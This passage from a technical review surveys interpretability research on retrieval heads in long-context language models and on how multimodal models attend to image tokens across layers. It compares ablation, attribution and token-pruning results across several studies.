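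A head could average 0.1 by copying a tenth of every needle or by copying a whole needle in a tenth of the tests. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. Twelve heads in Llama-2-7B-80K (Llama-2-7B with extra training on long texts) and 36 in Yi-6B-200K did so in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

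The retrieval heads are spread over many layers. One of the most consistent in Llama-2-7B-80K is head 19 in layer 16, about halfway through the model. The 18 heads that the paper labels in its graph of scores are in layers 6 to 23, roughly a fifth to three-quarters of the depth. At least eight of them are in the first 14 layers, whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues found that deleting the answer from a passage changed little in those layers. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a few strong heads barely change a layer's average, and Sun and colleagues measured only the last prompt token, while the copying score covers every answer token.

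### What happens when retrieval heads are missing

A copying score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model relies on that head. Wu and colleagues therefore blocked the 20 highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, about 2% of its 1,024 heads. The model scored 63.6 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 when they blocked 20 random heads. Every model they tested scored below 50 when they blocked 50 retrieval heads.

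With a few heads blocked, the models recalled only part of the needle, such as the park without the sandwich. With more blocked, they invented answers, such as going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When a model invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first tokens of the text, which act as an attention sink. Even with no heads blocked, models sometimes gave a wrong answer because their retrieval heads had attended to the wrong sentence.

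Random heads are a fairly weak control, because they may come from layers that matter less. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, uses a stricter control. From each layer, it removes as many random heads as that layer has retrieval heads.

Removing a head may also damage the model in general. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a few heads, typically in the first or second layer, whose removal harmed almost every ability. Without head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B (numbered from 0, about 6% of the depth), the model gave extremely low probabilities to every option in multiple-choice questions. If such a head were on a list of retrieval heads, removing it would make the model fail the needle test for reasons unrelated to retrieval. The models in Wu and colleagues' tests still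 wrote fluent sentences, which is reassuring but only weak evidence that their other abilities were intact.

Tests on other tasks also suggest that the damage is specific. On questions about recent news articles, which Mistral-7B could not have seen in training, blocking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score by 9.2% and then, with more heads blocked, by 23.1%. Blocking random heads made no significant difference. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, neither kind of blocking hurt direct answers much.

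Blocking retrieval heads reduced accuracy when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, a total of 540 metres. With 100 retrieval heads blocked, the model lost track of the number of sprints and answered 360. Wu and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning depends on fetching details from the question, while direct answers rely mostly on stored knowledge. One of their comparisons, on the GSM8K mathematics problems, can't support this conclusion because direct answers were correct less than 3% of the time even with every head intact, so blocking heads could hardly have reduced their accuracy.

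### Attention to relevant text in ordinary questions

Copying is only one way to use a passage. If a passage says that Paris welcomed the world's athletes in 1900, a head might help by attending to "welcomed", but it would get no credit in the copying score because that word never appears in the answer.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measure how much attention each head gives to the relevant text from the tokens of the question. If $Q$ is the set of question tokens and $E$ the set of tokens in the relevant passages, the score is:

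$$\mathrm{QR}_h = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in E} A^h_{ij}$$

This is the attention mass for one head, without averaging over the layer. A long passage can have an advantage over a short one, but it doesn't favour any head over another because all heads process the same passages. The procedure needs only labels showing which passages are relevant, not written answers. Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well chat assistants remember long conversations.

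In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Blocking the 32 heads with the highest copying scores did much less harm, even though those scores came from needle tests. The two sets had eight heads in common. Two random sets of 32 would share one on average, so the two kinds of score are related, but the heads they rank highest are largely different.

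Zhang and colleagues changed both the score and the examples, and tested each change separately by ranking passages with 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The BEIR column gives nDCG@10 on a collection of search tasks, and the last column gives the percentage of relevant passages in LongMemEval that the heads found.

| Heads used for ranking | Examples used to choose them | BEIR | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
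| 16 random heads | none | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| All heads | none | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| 16 by copying score | Needle tests | 43.4 | 81.5 |
| 16 by attention from the question | Needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 |
| 16 by attention from the question | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 |
| 16 by attention from the question | LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 |

On BEIR, most of the improvement over copying heads came from the new score, and using natural examples added less than a point. The choice of examples mattered more on LongMemEval, where the best heads were selected using examples from the same benchmark. The selection is fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues chose the top 64 heads from three separate samples of 128 questions, any two sets had at least 51 heads in common.

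A model's attention heads can find the right text even when the model often answers incorrectly. On CLIPPER, which tests whether models can tell if claims about books are true, the query-focused heads of Llama-3.2-3B ranked 94.6% of the needed chapters among the top five, compared with 98.2% for those of the 70B Llama model. But when each model received the chapters its own heads had chosen, the 3B model was right 24.4% of the time and the 70B model 74.1%.

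### Separating the passage from stored knowledge

The scores above rely on attention weights, so they leave out the value vectors and everything the model does with a head's output. Kahardipraja and colleagues instead work backwards from the answer using AttnLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers.

The method takes the model's score for one answer token, such as "firefighter", as the total relevance. Working from the last layer to the first, it divides this relevance among the components that produced each result, in proportion to what they contributed. In a much simplified model, for example, "firefighter" might have a score of 10, with three heads contributing 6, 5 and −1. These amounts are the heads' relevance, and the method then divides each amount among the tokens from which the head took information. Negative relevance means that a component lowered the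 answer's score.

The total stays the same at every layer, a principle that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls conservation. If $R^{(\ell)}_d$ is the relevance of number $d$ in the vectors at layer $\ell$, and $f(x)$ is the answer's score:

$$\sum_d R^{(1)}_d = \sum_d R^{(2)}_d = \cdots = f(x)$$

Relevance is easy to divide among the terms of a sum, but a transformer also contains steps that are not sums, such as the softmax and normalisation, and each needs its own rule. For a simple activation function in a feed-forward network, for example, the method passes the relevance straight back to its input. Some early versions for transformers skipped the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP adds rules that keep the results stable at the non-linear steps.

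*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) already used relevance propagation to score heads in translation models. AttnLRP scores every head in a single backward pass, whereas removing heads one at a time would take 1,024 runs of Llama-3.1-8B for each answer. Unlike attention rollout, relevance propagation depends on the answer, so the answers "boxer" and "firefighter" can get different explanations from the same attention weights.

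To separate the two sources of knowledge, Kahardipraja and colleagues used passages with false information, like the one that makes Mike Tyson a firefighter. They added up each head's positive relevance, $R_h$, for the false answer when the model had the passage. Then they subtracted its average relevance for the true answer when the model had only the question:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{with passage}}\left[R_h(\text{false answer})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{question only}}\left[R_h(\text{true answer})\right]$$

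The 100 heads with the highest values are called in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are called parametric heads. Heads in the middle of the ranking contribute to both kinds of answer or to neither. Because the score leaves out negative relevance, it can't be used to identify heads that suppress an answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 in-context heads reduced the share of correct answers about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' copying score. Part of this difference may come from choosing the in-context heads on question-answering examples and the copying heads on needle tests. But the in-context heads also mattered on TriviaQA, a question set not used to choose them.

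Removing parametric heads had little effect when the model had a passage, though it slightly increased the model's use of false passages. But removing in-context heads also harmed answers from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some in-context heads process the question itself, which the model needs whether it answers from a passage or from memory.

They checked by measuring how much relevance each head's attention weights received on the question's tokens and on the answer's tokens in the passage. Relevance on the question peaked in the middle layers, and relevance on the answer peaked later. This order makes sense because a model has to identify what information is needed before it can pick out the answer. They call the heads with high relevance on the question "task heads" and use "retrieval heads" only for those with high relevance on the answer.

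The researchers also tested what these heads do by using them in other prompts. They recorded the task heads' outputs for a question such as "What is his occupation?" and inserted them at the end of another person's biography, with no question in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B answered the missing question in 94.75% of cases, compared with 18.00% for random heads. To test the retrieval heads, the researchers hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and increased those heads' attention to it. The model then copied the title in 93.45% of cases, compared with 15.94% for random heads. Inserting the parametric heads' outputs worked less well, succeeding in 38.84% of cases, compared with 6.68% for random heads. The results for task and retrieval heads are stronger evidence than removing heads alone, because they show that changing a small group of heads is enough to produce the behaviour.

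### Active heads change from token to token

All these methods produce a fixed list of heads by averaging over many examples. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the copying test to each generated token separately. A head counts as active at a given step if its largest attention weight falls on a needle token that matches the token the model is about to write. The needles were random strings of characters, which the models could not have seen in training.

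In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at some point. Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with the fixed top 20 using Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) and found an average of 0.35.

That overlap looks small partly because the sets differ in size. Even if all 13 active heads were among the fixed 20, the similarity would be only 13/20, or 0.65. The last column of the table gives this upper limit for each model.

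| Model | Heads | Active per token | Active at some point | Overlap with fixed top 20 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 (23%) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 (22%) | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 (36%) | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 (11%) | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 (23%) | 0.18 | 0.31 |

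In Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed list of the top 100 heads, a tenth of the model's total, includes most of the heads active on a given token, while a list of 20 misses many of them. When Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with the top 100, the similarity fell to 0.12, which they take as evidence that the active heads do not simply rotate within a larger fixed group. But with 13 active heads and 100 fixed ones, the similarity can't exceed 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that about 95% of the active heads were in the top 100.

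The changes from token to token still matter. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues ran the model normally at each step, noted the active heads, blocked them and generated the token again. Llama-3.1-8B failed almost every needle test. Blocking about the same number of heads from the fixed list did far less harm. When they blocked the active heads, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 became active instead, but accuracy still dropped to zero at 20 blocked heads. The test is strict, because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong.

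A similar pattern appears on HotPotQA, where the answer often isn't copied directly from the context. Each head's score was the share of its attention on the supporting facts, leaving out attention sinks and the most recent tokens. Blocking the heads that scored highest at each step again hurt performance more than blocking a fixed set.

Choosing heads step by step has so far had mixed practical results. Lin and colleagues used five heads to decide which parts of a HotPotQA prompt the model could see. With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing new heads at each step gave an F1 score of 0.559, compared with 0.510 for a fixed five. With Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better, scoring 0.539 compared with 0.499. For the other three models, the two methods differed by less than 0.02.

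### Scoring what a head adds to the answer

Even a token-by-token copying test misses heads that attend to one word and help produce another. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the model must answer "Yuki" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while its output raises the score of "Yuki". The paper's method, LOCOS, measures that output.

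If $u_y$ is the trained vector that the model uses to score the correct answer token $y$ after the last layer, then the contribution of position $j$ through head $h$ is:

$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \left(A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O\, v_j\right)$$

In one illustration, head A gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is unrelated to "Yuki", so $\phi$ is about 0. Head B gives it a weight of only 0.08 but has a $\phi$ of 1.3. LOCOS therefore ranks head B above head A, the reverse of their order by attention weight. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights also include the value vectors, but they measure a token's part in one layer's output, not its effect on a particular answer.

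Some heads raise the answer's score whatever they attend to, for instance because the word is common. To remove this effect, LOCOS subtracts the contribution from the rest of the text, scaled down to the length of the needle. For a needle $E$ in a text of $N$ tokens:

$$S_h = \sum_{j \in E} \phi_j - \frac{|E|}{N - |E|} \sum_{j \notin E} \phi_j$$

If a 20-token needle contributes 1.3 and the other 2,000 tokens contribute 30 in total, the second term is 30 × 20/2,000 = 0.3, and the head's score is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. The final score is the average over all answer tokens in the examples that the model answers correctly.

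Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share few words with the needle. They disabled heads by replacing each head's query with that head's average query, so the head no longer responded to the question. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more words match the expected answer in the same order. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads.

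| 50 heads disabled | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Highest copying scores on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Highest copying scores on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Same contrast as LOCOS, attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Highest LOCOS scores | 0.000 |

The fourth row is a control that compares the needle with the rest of the text, as LOCOS does, but ignores what the head adds to the answer. This comparison accounts for about half of the gap between LOCOS and the best earlier method, and measuring the head's output accounts for the other half. LOCOS doesn't have this advantage in every model. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the 20 heads that scored highest on attention alone reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 LOCOS heads.

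Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that contributed strongly to the answer, but mostly from text outside the needle, to check that the score hadn't fallen simply because they had removed heads chosen for raising it. ROUGE-L stayed near its original level. Disabling the top LOCOS heads also left simple arithmetic and knowledge of well-known facts intact, so these heads aren't necessary for every task.

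Disabling 50 LOCOS heads also cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08, and on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a long story, from 0.62 to 0.20. Across six models and these two tasks, disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the twelve cases. For the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, disabling copying heads did more harm on MuSiQue, perhaps because its questions require both copying and interpretation.

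LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, not its effect through later layers. This could bias it towards late layers, and the highest scores in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B are concentrated there. Gema and colleagues checked two models with another method, which measures the effect of restoring individual activations. It also placed the ten most important heads in the upper layers, but only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were on the LOCOS list. LOCOS seems good at finding a group of heads that matters, but its ranking of individual heads is much less certain.

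### How far the heads carry over to other tasks and models

Different tasks in the same model rely on overlapping sets of heads. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that most natural tasks had head scores similar to those of their artificial versions, with cosine similarities above 0.66. Head scores for question answering were much less similar to those for a task that asked for the number of the document containing a fact. Heads that attended to the fact itself differed even more from the question-answering heads.

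In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues examined eight kinds of fact extraction from the annual reports that US companies file with regulators. For each task, they ranked the query-focused heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then removed the top heads for one task and tested the model on all eight. Performance fell widely across the tasks, which suggests that they share a pool of heads. But all eight tasks extract facts from the same type of document, so less similar tasks might still use separate heads.

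However, unusual damage from removing one task's heads in one model poorly predicted the damage in another, with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of only 0.02 to 0.15. Which tasks failed easily was more consistent across models, with an $R^2$ of 0.18 to 0.59. Some kinds of extraction therefore seem to depend more on retrieval heads, whichever model performs them.

Anand and colleagues also put the original outputs of the query-focused heads back into the damaged models. This restored much of the correct answer's lost probability, and in some cases nearly all of it. Restoring the outputs of other heads from the same layers did not help.

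Wu and colleagues compared models by matching heads by layer and head number, then correlating their scores. Correlations between a base model and its further-trained version were 0.84 to 0.91, so the same heads kept the same role. The image-reading models InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, both built on Qwen3 language models, also have heads in common, according to *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026).

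The correlations between model families were close to zero. This is only weak evidence that the families retrieve text differently, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. Two models could have identical retrieval heads in a different order and still show no correlation. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests comparing heads in other ways, such as by what they do, when they develop in training and how they interact with other parts of the model. If heads are compared by what they do, every family that Wu and colleagues tested has retrieval heads.

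Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found that copying scores were concentrated in a small group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B but spread more widely in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. They blocked 40 heads in the Llama model and 79 in Qwen3-8B, then trained each model to prefer its normal answers to the ones it gave with those heads blocked. This training raised the Llama model's score on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68 with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The copying scores of the 40 heads rose by 0.051 on average, while those of the other heads barely changed.

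Qwen3-8B improved less, from 44.73 to 45.62. Blocking random heads during the same kind of training gave a slightly higher score, 45.86. Ma and Okazaki think the gain was smaller because the remaining heads partly compensate for the blocked ones. A short list of retrieval heads therefore captures less of the mechanism in a model like Qwen3-8B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

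## How concentrated attention to an image is at each layer

An image usually takes up far more of the prompt than a retrieved passage. LLaVA-1.5-7B turns a photograph into 576 tokens, and 1,024 heads across 32 layers can attend to all of them. Researchers often call this attention sparse, which may mean that the image matters in only a few layers, that only a few of its tokens matter, or that only a few heads attend to the relevant part. One of these can be true without the others, since the image might matter in only one layer, where every head spreads its attention over all 576 tokens.

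### Low attention after the first two layers

In 2024, Chen and colleagues recorded where LLaVA-1.5-7B attends while it writes, using 1,000 images with questions and other tasks. In the last 30 of its 32 layers, 85% of the attention went to the system prompt, a standard instruction at the start of the text. The average system-prompt token received 472 times as much attention as the average image token in these layers, up from about twice as much in the first two. LLaVA's system prompt is about 35 tokens long, so the whole image received roughly 3% of the attention in the later layers.

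Chen and colleagues built FastV to reduce computation on image tokens that receive little attention. After a chosen layer, FastV ranks the image tokens by the average attention they receive from all other tokens and drops the lowest-ranked ones from the remaining layers. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on image captions (Nocaps) and questions about images (A-OKVQA), along with its average across four tests.

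| Image tokens dropped | After layer | Nocaps | A-OKVQA | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8 | 76.7 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 2 (6% of depth) | 99.7 | 77.0 | 69.7 |
| 75% | 2 | 94.6 | 75.5 | 67.1 |
| 90% | 2 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 55.2 |
| 90% | 5 (16%) | 88.6 | 70.6 | 63.1 |

Dropping half the image tokens after layer 2 saved about 45% of the computation with almost no loss in performance. The other 288 tokens stayed available in every later layer, so this result shows that image tokens are redundant but doesn't show that the later layers can do without the image. Dropping 90% made performance much worse, especially on captions, and waiting until layer 5 avoided much of that loss. *STAR* (2025) also reports better results from dropping tokens at intermediate layers. Performance evidently depends on information the model gets from the image after layer 2, even though the image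 receives little attention there.

### Blocking the image at chosen layers

Attention knockout tests this more directly. The researcher masks the scores between text tokens and image tokens at chosen layers, so the text can't attend to the image there. *ViCA* first disabled this attention one layer at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared the output probabilities before ($p$) and after ($p'$), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

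$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

If blocking a layer changes the probabilities of two possible answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Counting from 0, layers 0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14 stood out. They lie at 3% to 6%, 25% to 38% and 47% of the model's depth. The paper then blocked layers in groups, without retraining the model.

| Layers where text can attend to the image | GQA | TextVQA | POPE | Average, relative to the normal model |
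|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 61.9 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 100% |
| Only the eight | 54.4 | 51.3 | 86.1 | 93.5% |
| Only the other 24 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 70.4 | 63.0% |
| None | 29.9 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 46.2% |

Blocking the image at every layer reduced the model's performance by 53.8% and left it near chance on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. Blocking it at all but the eight layers reduced performance by 6.5%, while blocking it at only those eight reduced performance by 37.0%. These last two losses add up to 43.5%, less than the loss from blocking every layer, so the two groups of layers can partly compensate for each other.

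The averages seem to include tests that the paper lists elsewhere. Averaging the three scores above with a fourth, MME, would give 91.9%, 70.5% and 48.9%. The loss from blocking the eight layers would then be closer to 30%, but the order of the results would stay the same.

*ViCA* also tested whether the image tokens need to change inside the language model. Stopping them from attending to one another reduced average performance to 91.7% of the original, and skipping their feed-forward networks reduced it to 71.2%. Retraining raised these figures to 100.2% and 99.2%. *SPIDER* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also found that the attention updates of image tokens usually mattered less than the feed-forward ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The final *ViCA* design never updates the image tokens and lets text attend to them in only a few layers, much like Llama-3.2-Vision. It retained 98%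 of the original accuracy with 4% of the image-related computation.

**Whether the first layers use the image.** Knockout can exaggerate a layer's importance because the softmax gives the blocked weight to other tokens, which may do harm even if the image supplied nothing useful. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by moving all the attention on the image to one randomly chosen image token. This keeps the total attention on the image the same but removes nearly all the image's content. The table gives GQA scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which normally scores 61.95. Layer numbers start from 1.

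| Layers changed | Attention to the image blocked | Attention moved to one image token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| Middle layers | 51.73 | 49.42 |

In the early layers, attending to a single random patch worked nearly as well as attending to the whole image, so those layers need a token to attend to but don't depend on what the image shows. In the middle layers, moving the attention to one token was even worse than blocking it, so the model needs the image's content there.

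These results cast doubt on part of an influential earlier study, *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention from the question to the image in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. The probability of the correct answer fell by about 60% when they blocked layers around 0 to 4, and by about 21% on four of six question types when they blocked layers around 10 (roughly 27% of the depth). They concluded that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and later receive details of the relevant objects.

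However, Zhang and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time, and every window centred on layers 0 to 4 includes layer 0, so blocking layer 0 could account for the entire first drop. VisiPruner's tests support this explanation. Blocking the first layer lowered the average score of two LLaVA-1.5 models from 72.6 to 65.2, but blocking the next six lowered it only to 72.1 when the system prompt could absorb the attention instead.

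The second drop is better evidence that the model takes in image content. It came mainly from blocking the patches that showed the objects mentioned in the question, which a general disturbance would not explain.

Training can also make the earliest layers unnecessary for processing images. *DeepInsert* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the image tokens enter partway through the language model. The average score stayed the same or rose slightly when they entered at layer 4, and fell by about 1% when they entered at layer 8, a quarter of the way through the 7B model.

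The last layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B depend little, if at all, on the image. When Fan and colleagues removed the image tokens from layer 20 onwards (63% of the way through the model), the GQA score fell from 61.95 to 59.13. When they removed the tokens only from layer 26 onwards (81%), the score was 61.91.

### From the image to the question to the answer

For a short answer, the last prompt token may hardly need to attend to the image. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, blocking that attention had a negligible effect. Blocking the last token's attention to the question reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Image information therefore reached the question tokens first and then the last token.

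The logit lens shows the answer appearing soon after this transfer. When asked whether a door is made of wood or metal, the model gives "wood" a high probability in the middle layers and switches to the capitalised "Wood" in later layers.

Long descriptions need the image more directly. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs, then blocked different routes through its 80 layers. A second language model compared the objects in each new description with those in the original, and the match was scored with F1. Because this comparison is imperfect, a score of about 0.8 means little or no damage.

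| Access to the image | F1 |
|---|---|
| Question tokens only | 0.4 |
| Generated tokens only | 0 |
| Layers 20–40 only (25% to 50% of depth) | 0.75–0.81 |

When the generated tokens could get information about the image only through the question tokens, the model still described a man in sunglasses outdoors. But it missed his phone and military uniform, and described his white cap as black. The question was only "describe the image", so its tokens must have gathered the general content from the photograph. Without the restriction, the generated tokens took finer details directly from the image.

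When the question tokens had no access to the image, the model said it couldn't describe images or repeated an apology. Disturbing the early layers probably didn't cause this, because blocking the image in every layer before 20 and after 40 did little harm.

VisiPruner found a similar difference between short and long answers. Fan and colleagues let LLaVA-1.5-7B process the image and question normally, then removed the image tokens while it wrote its answer. The score on GQA, where answers are a word or two, barely changed (62.0 to 61.7). The score on MM-Vet, which includes longer answers, fell from 31.2 to 26.1. Removing the image tokens from layers 9 to 15 alone lowered the MM-Vet score to 28.3, while removing them from layers 1 to 8 raised the score to 33.8.

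### How low attention can carry enough information

FastV's measurements seem to conflict with the knockout results, because the middle layers seem unlikely to get much from an image that has only 3% of the attention after layer 2. Part of the explanation is that Chen and colleagues measured attention from the tokens the model was writing. By then the question tokens had already taken in image information, and the new tokens could get it by attending to the question.

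The 3% is also an average over 30 layers, which would hide a modest rise in some of them. Kaduri and colleagues plotted the attention in each layer of InternVL2-76B separately. The image's share was high in layers 0 to 5, fell sharply, then rose moderately in layers 20 to 40, which were sufficient in the knockout test. Even in those layers, most of the attention went to the question, which made up less than 5% of the tokens.

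A small attention weight can also have a large effect, because the value vector of a relevant patch can be much longer than a sink's. The patch's information then stays in the residual stream, so later layers can use it without attending to the image again.

The strong attention in the first layers is more puzzling, since the image's content matters so little there. Choraria and colleagues, citing other studies, suggest that this pattern is specific to LLaVA, but Kaduri and colleagues' graph for InternVL2-76B is evidence against that.

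### How many image tokens the model needs

In the middle layers, keeping only a few image tokens barely lowers a model's score. When Fan and colleagues kept only the 5% with the most attention (about 29 of 576), the average score of their two LLaVA-1.5 models fell from 72.6 to 71.3. Hiding the 10% with the most attention in layers 9 to 15 (28% to 47% of the depth) lowered the 7B model's GQA score from 61.95 to 54.09, while hiding the 10% with the least left it at 61.93.

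The same test gave a very different result in layers 1 and 2. Hiding the tenth of the image that received the most attention left GQA unchanged at 62.0. Hiding the other 90% lowered the two models' average only to 71.5. The same patches also received the most attention regardless of the question, so attention in these layers can't show which parts of the image the answer depends on.

Kaduri and colleagues found similar redundancy in InternVL2-76B. They saved the tokens of the request "describe the image", together with the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention in each layer, and had the model answer new yes-or-no questions from them. Accuracy was 81.5% with these 201 tokens, compared with 84.8% with the 1,695 used for the full image. The saved text tokens alone gave 61.0%, 2% of the image tokens alone gave 62.4%, and the two together gave 77.2%, so the general information in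 the text tokens and the details in the image tokens complement each other.

**Attention as a guide to which tokens to drop.** Even in the middle layers, other measures can select image tokens better than attention does. Fan and colleagues removed one image token at a time from the attention calculation and measured the change in the output at the last prompt token. They did not rescale the remaining weights, so the length of this change equals the length of the removed token's weighted value vectors. This is close to the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for text. The table compares ways of reducing the image to about ten tokens.

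| Basis for choosing the tokens | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens kept | 62.0 | 58.2 | 31.2 |
| Change in the attention output | 61.3 | 57.8 | 31.9 |
| Attention from the last text token | 60.3 | 57.1 | 25.4 |
| Attention from the instruction tokens | 58.0 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| Attention from the image tokens | 55.2 | 52.0 | 20.9 |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the attention methods always chose ten tokens at layer 16, while the other method could vary the number and the layer. But the large differences among the attention methods also show how much the choice of reading token matters. FastV averages attention from all tokens, most of which in LLaVA are image tokens, so its ranking probably resembles that of the weakest method in the table.

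FastV's success is therefore poor evidence that the parts of an image that get the most attention are the important ones. Image tokens are so redundant that almost any half of them is enough. When Chen and colleagues dropped a random half after layer 2, a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.2 on A-OKVQA, compared with 78.4 when they used attention to choose which half to drop. On Nocaps, the scores were 99.5 and 100.1.

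Attention is a poor guide to which image tokens matter, partly because of sinks. Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 40% of the image tokens entering the language model carry no information specific to the image. Some of these are sinks, and others, which they call dead tokens, receive little attention and have little influence. The model performs as well without either kind. Ranking tokens by attention would correctly discard the dead tokens but keep the sinks. Position can also make attention misleading, and *SPIDER* lists several recent methods that avoid relying on text-to-image attention alone for that reason.

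A layer may focus sharply on a part of the image that is irrelevant to the question. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 photographs. In the middle layers, the heads that attended most to the image focused on relevant objects. In the last layers, attention shifted towards patches that heads with little attention to the image had focused on in layer 1. Some late layers had lower attention entropy than the middle ones, which normally indicates sharper focus, but they attended to the wrong patches.

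The entropy figures need some caution because the published formula uses raw attention weights without first dividing them by the image's total. It therefore mixes how concentrated the attention is with how much the image receives. An image that receives 0.03 of the attention, spread evenly over 576 patches, would have an entropy of 0.30, while one that receives 0.30, spread evenly over ten patches, would have an entropy of 1.05. A late layer could therefore score low simply because it gives the image little attention. The evidence for the shift in location is separate and comes from a comparison of attention maps.

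Kaduri and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in InternVL2-76B, with attention more spread out in the middle layers and focused on a few meaningless positions in the early and late ones. They averaged over all heads and all the words in a description, which can make focused attention look spread out. For individual objects, attention in the middle layers peaked within one token of the right object in almost 73% of cases.

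### The favoured features in Llama-3.2-Vision

Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image out of the text sequence, and its cross-attention layers are sparse in a different way. Lee and colleagues found that all of these layers in the 11B model concentrate their attention on largely the same image features. Within each layer, nearly every text token attends to the same features. They conclude that this pattern doesn't depend on the question, although the maps they show compare tokens within a text rather than separate questions about one image.

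They used this regularity to trim the image. At the first cross-attention layer, 10% of the way through the model, each head selects the image features that receive the most attention from the text. The model keeps every feature that any head selected and discards the rest for all later layers. When each head selected 5%, the model kept 14.2% of the features on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions. If 32 heads had chosen independently, they would have kept about 81%, so the heads largely agree on which features to favour.

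That agreement could mean that the favoured features are informative, or that they are sinks. Sinks are quite likely in this design because the softmax in a cross-attention layer covers only image features. A head with nothing useful to take from the image can't put its weight on the first text token, so the weight has to go somewhere in the image. Using the same few features every time would produce the pattern that Lee and colleagues found. Features favoured for their relevance should vary more with the text.

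The trimming results suggest that sinks aren't the whole explanation.

| Features kept | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 41% to 49%, by attention | 71.4 | 1669.1 | 47.3 | 88.3 |
| 50%, every second feature | 71.8 | 1627.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| 50%, at random | 67.0 | 1537.1 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

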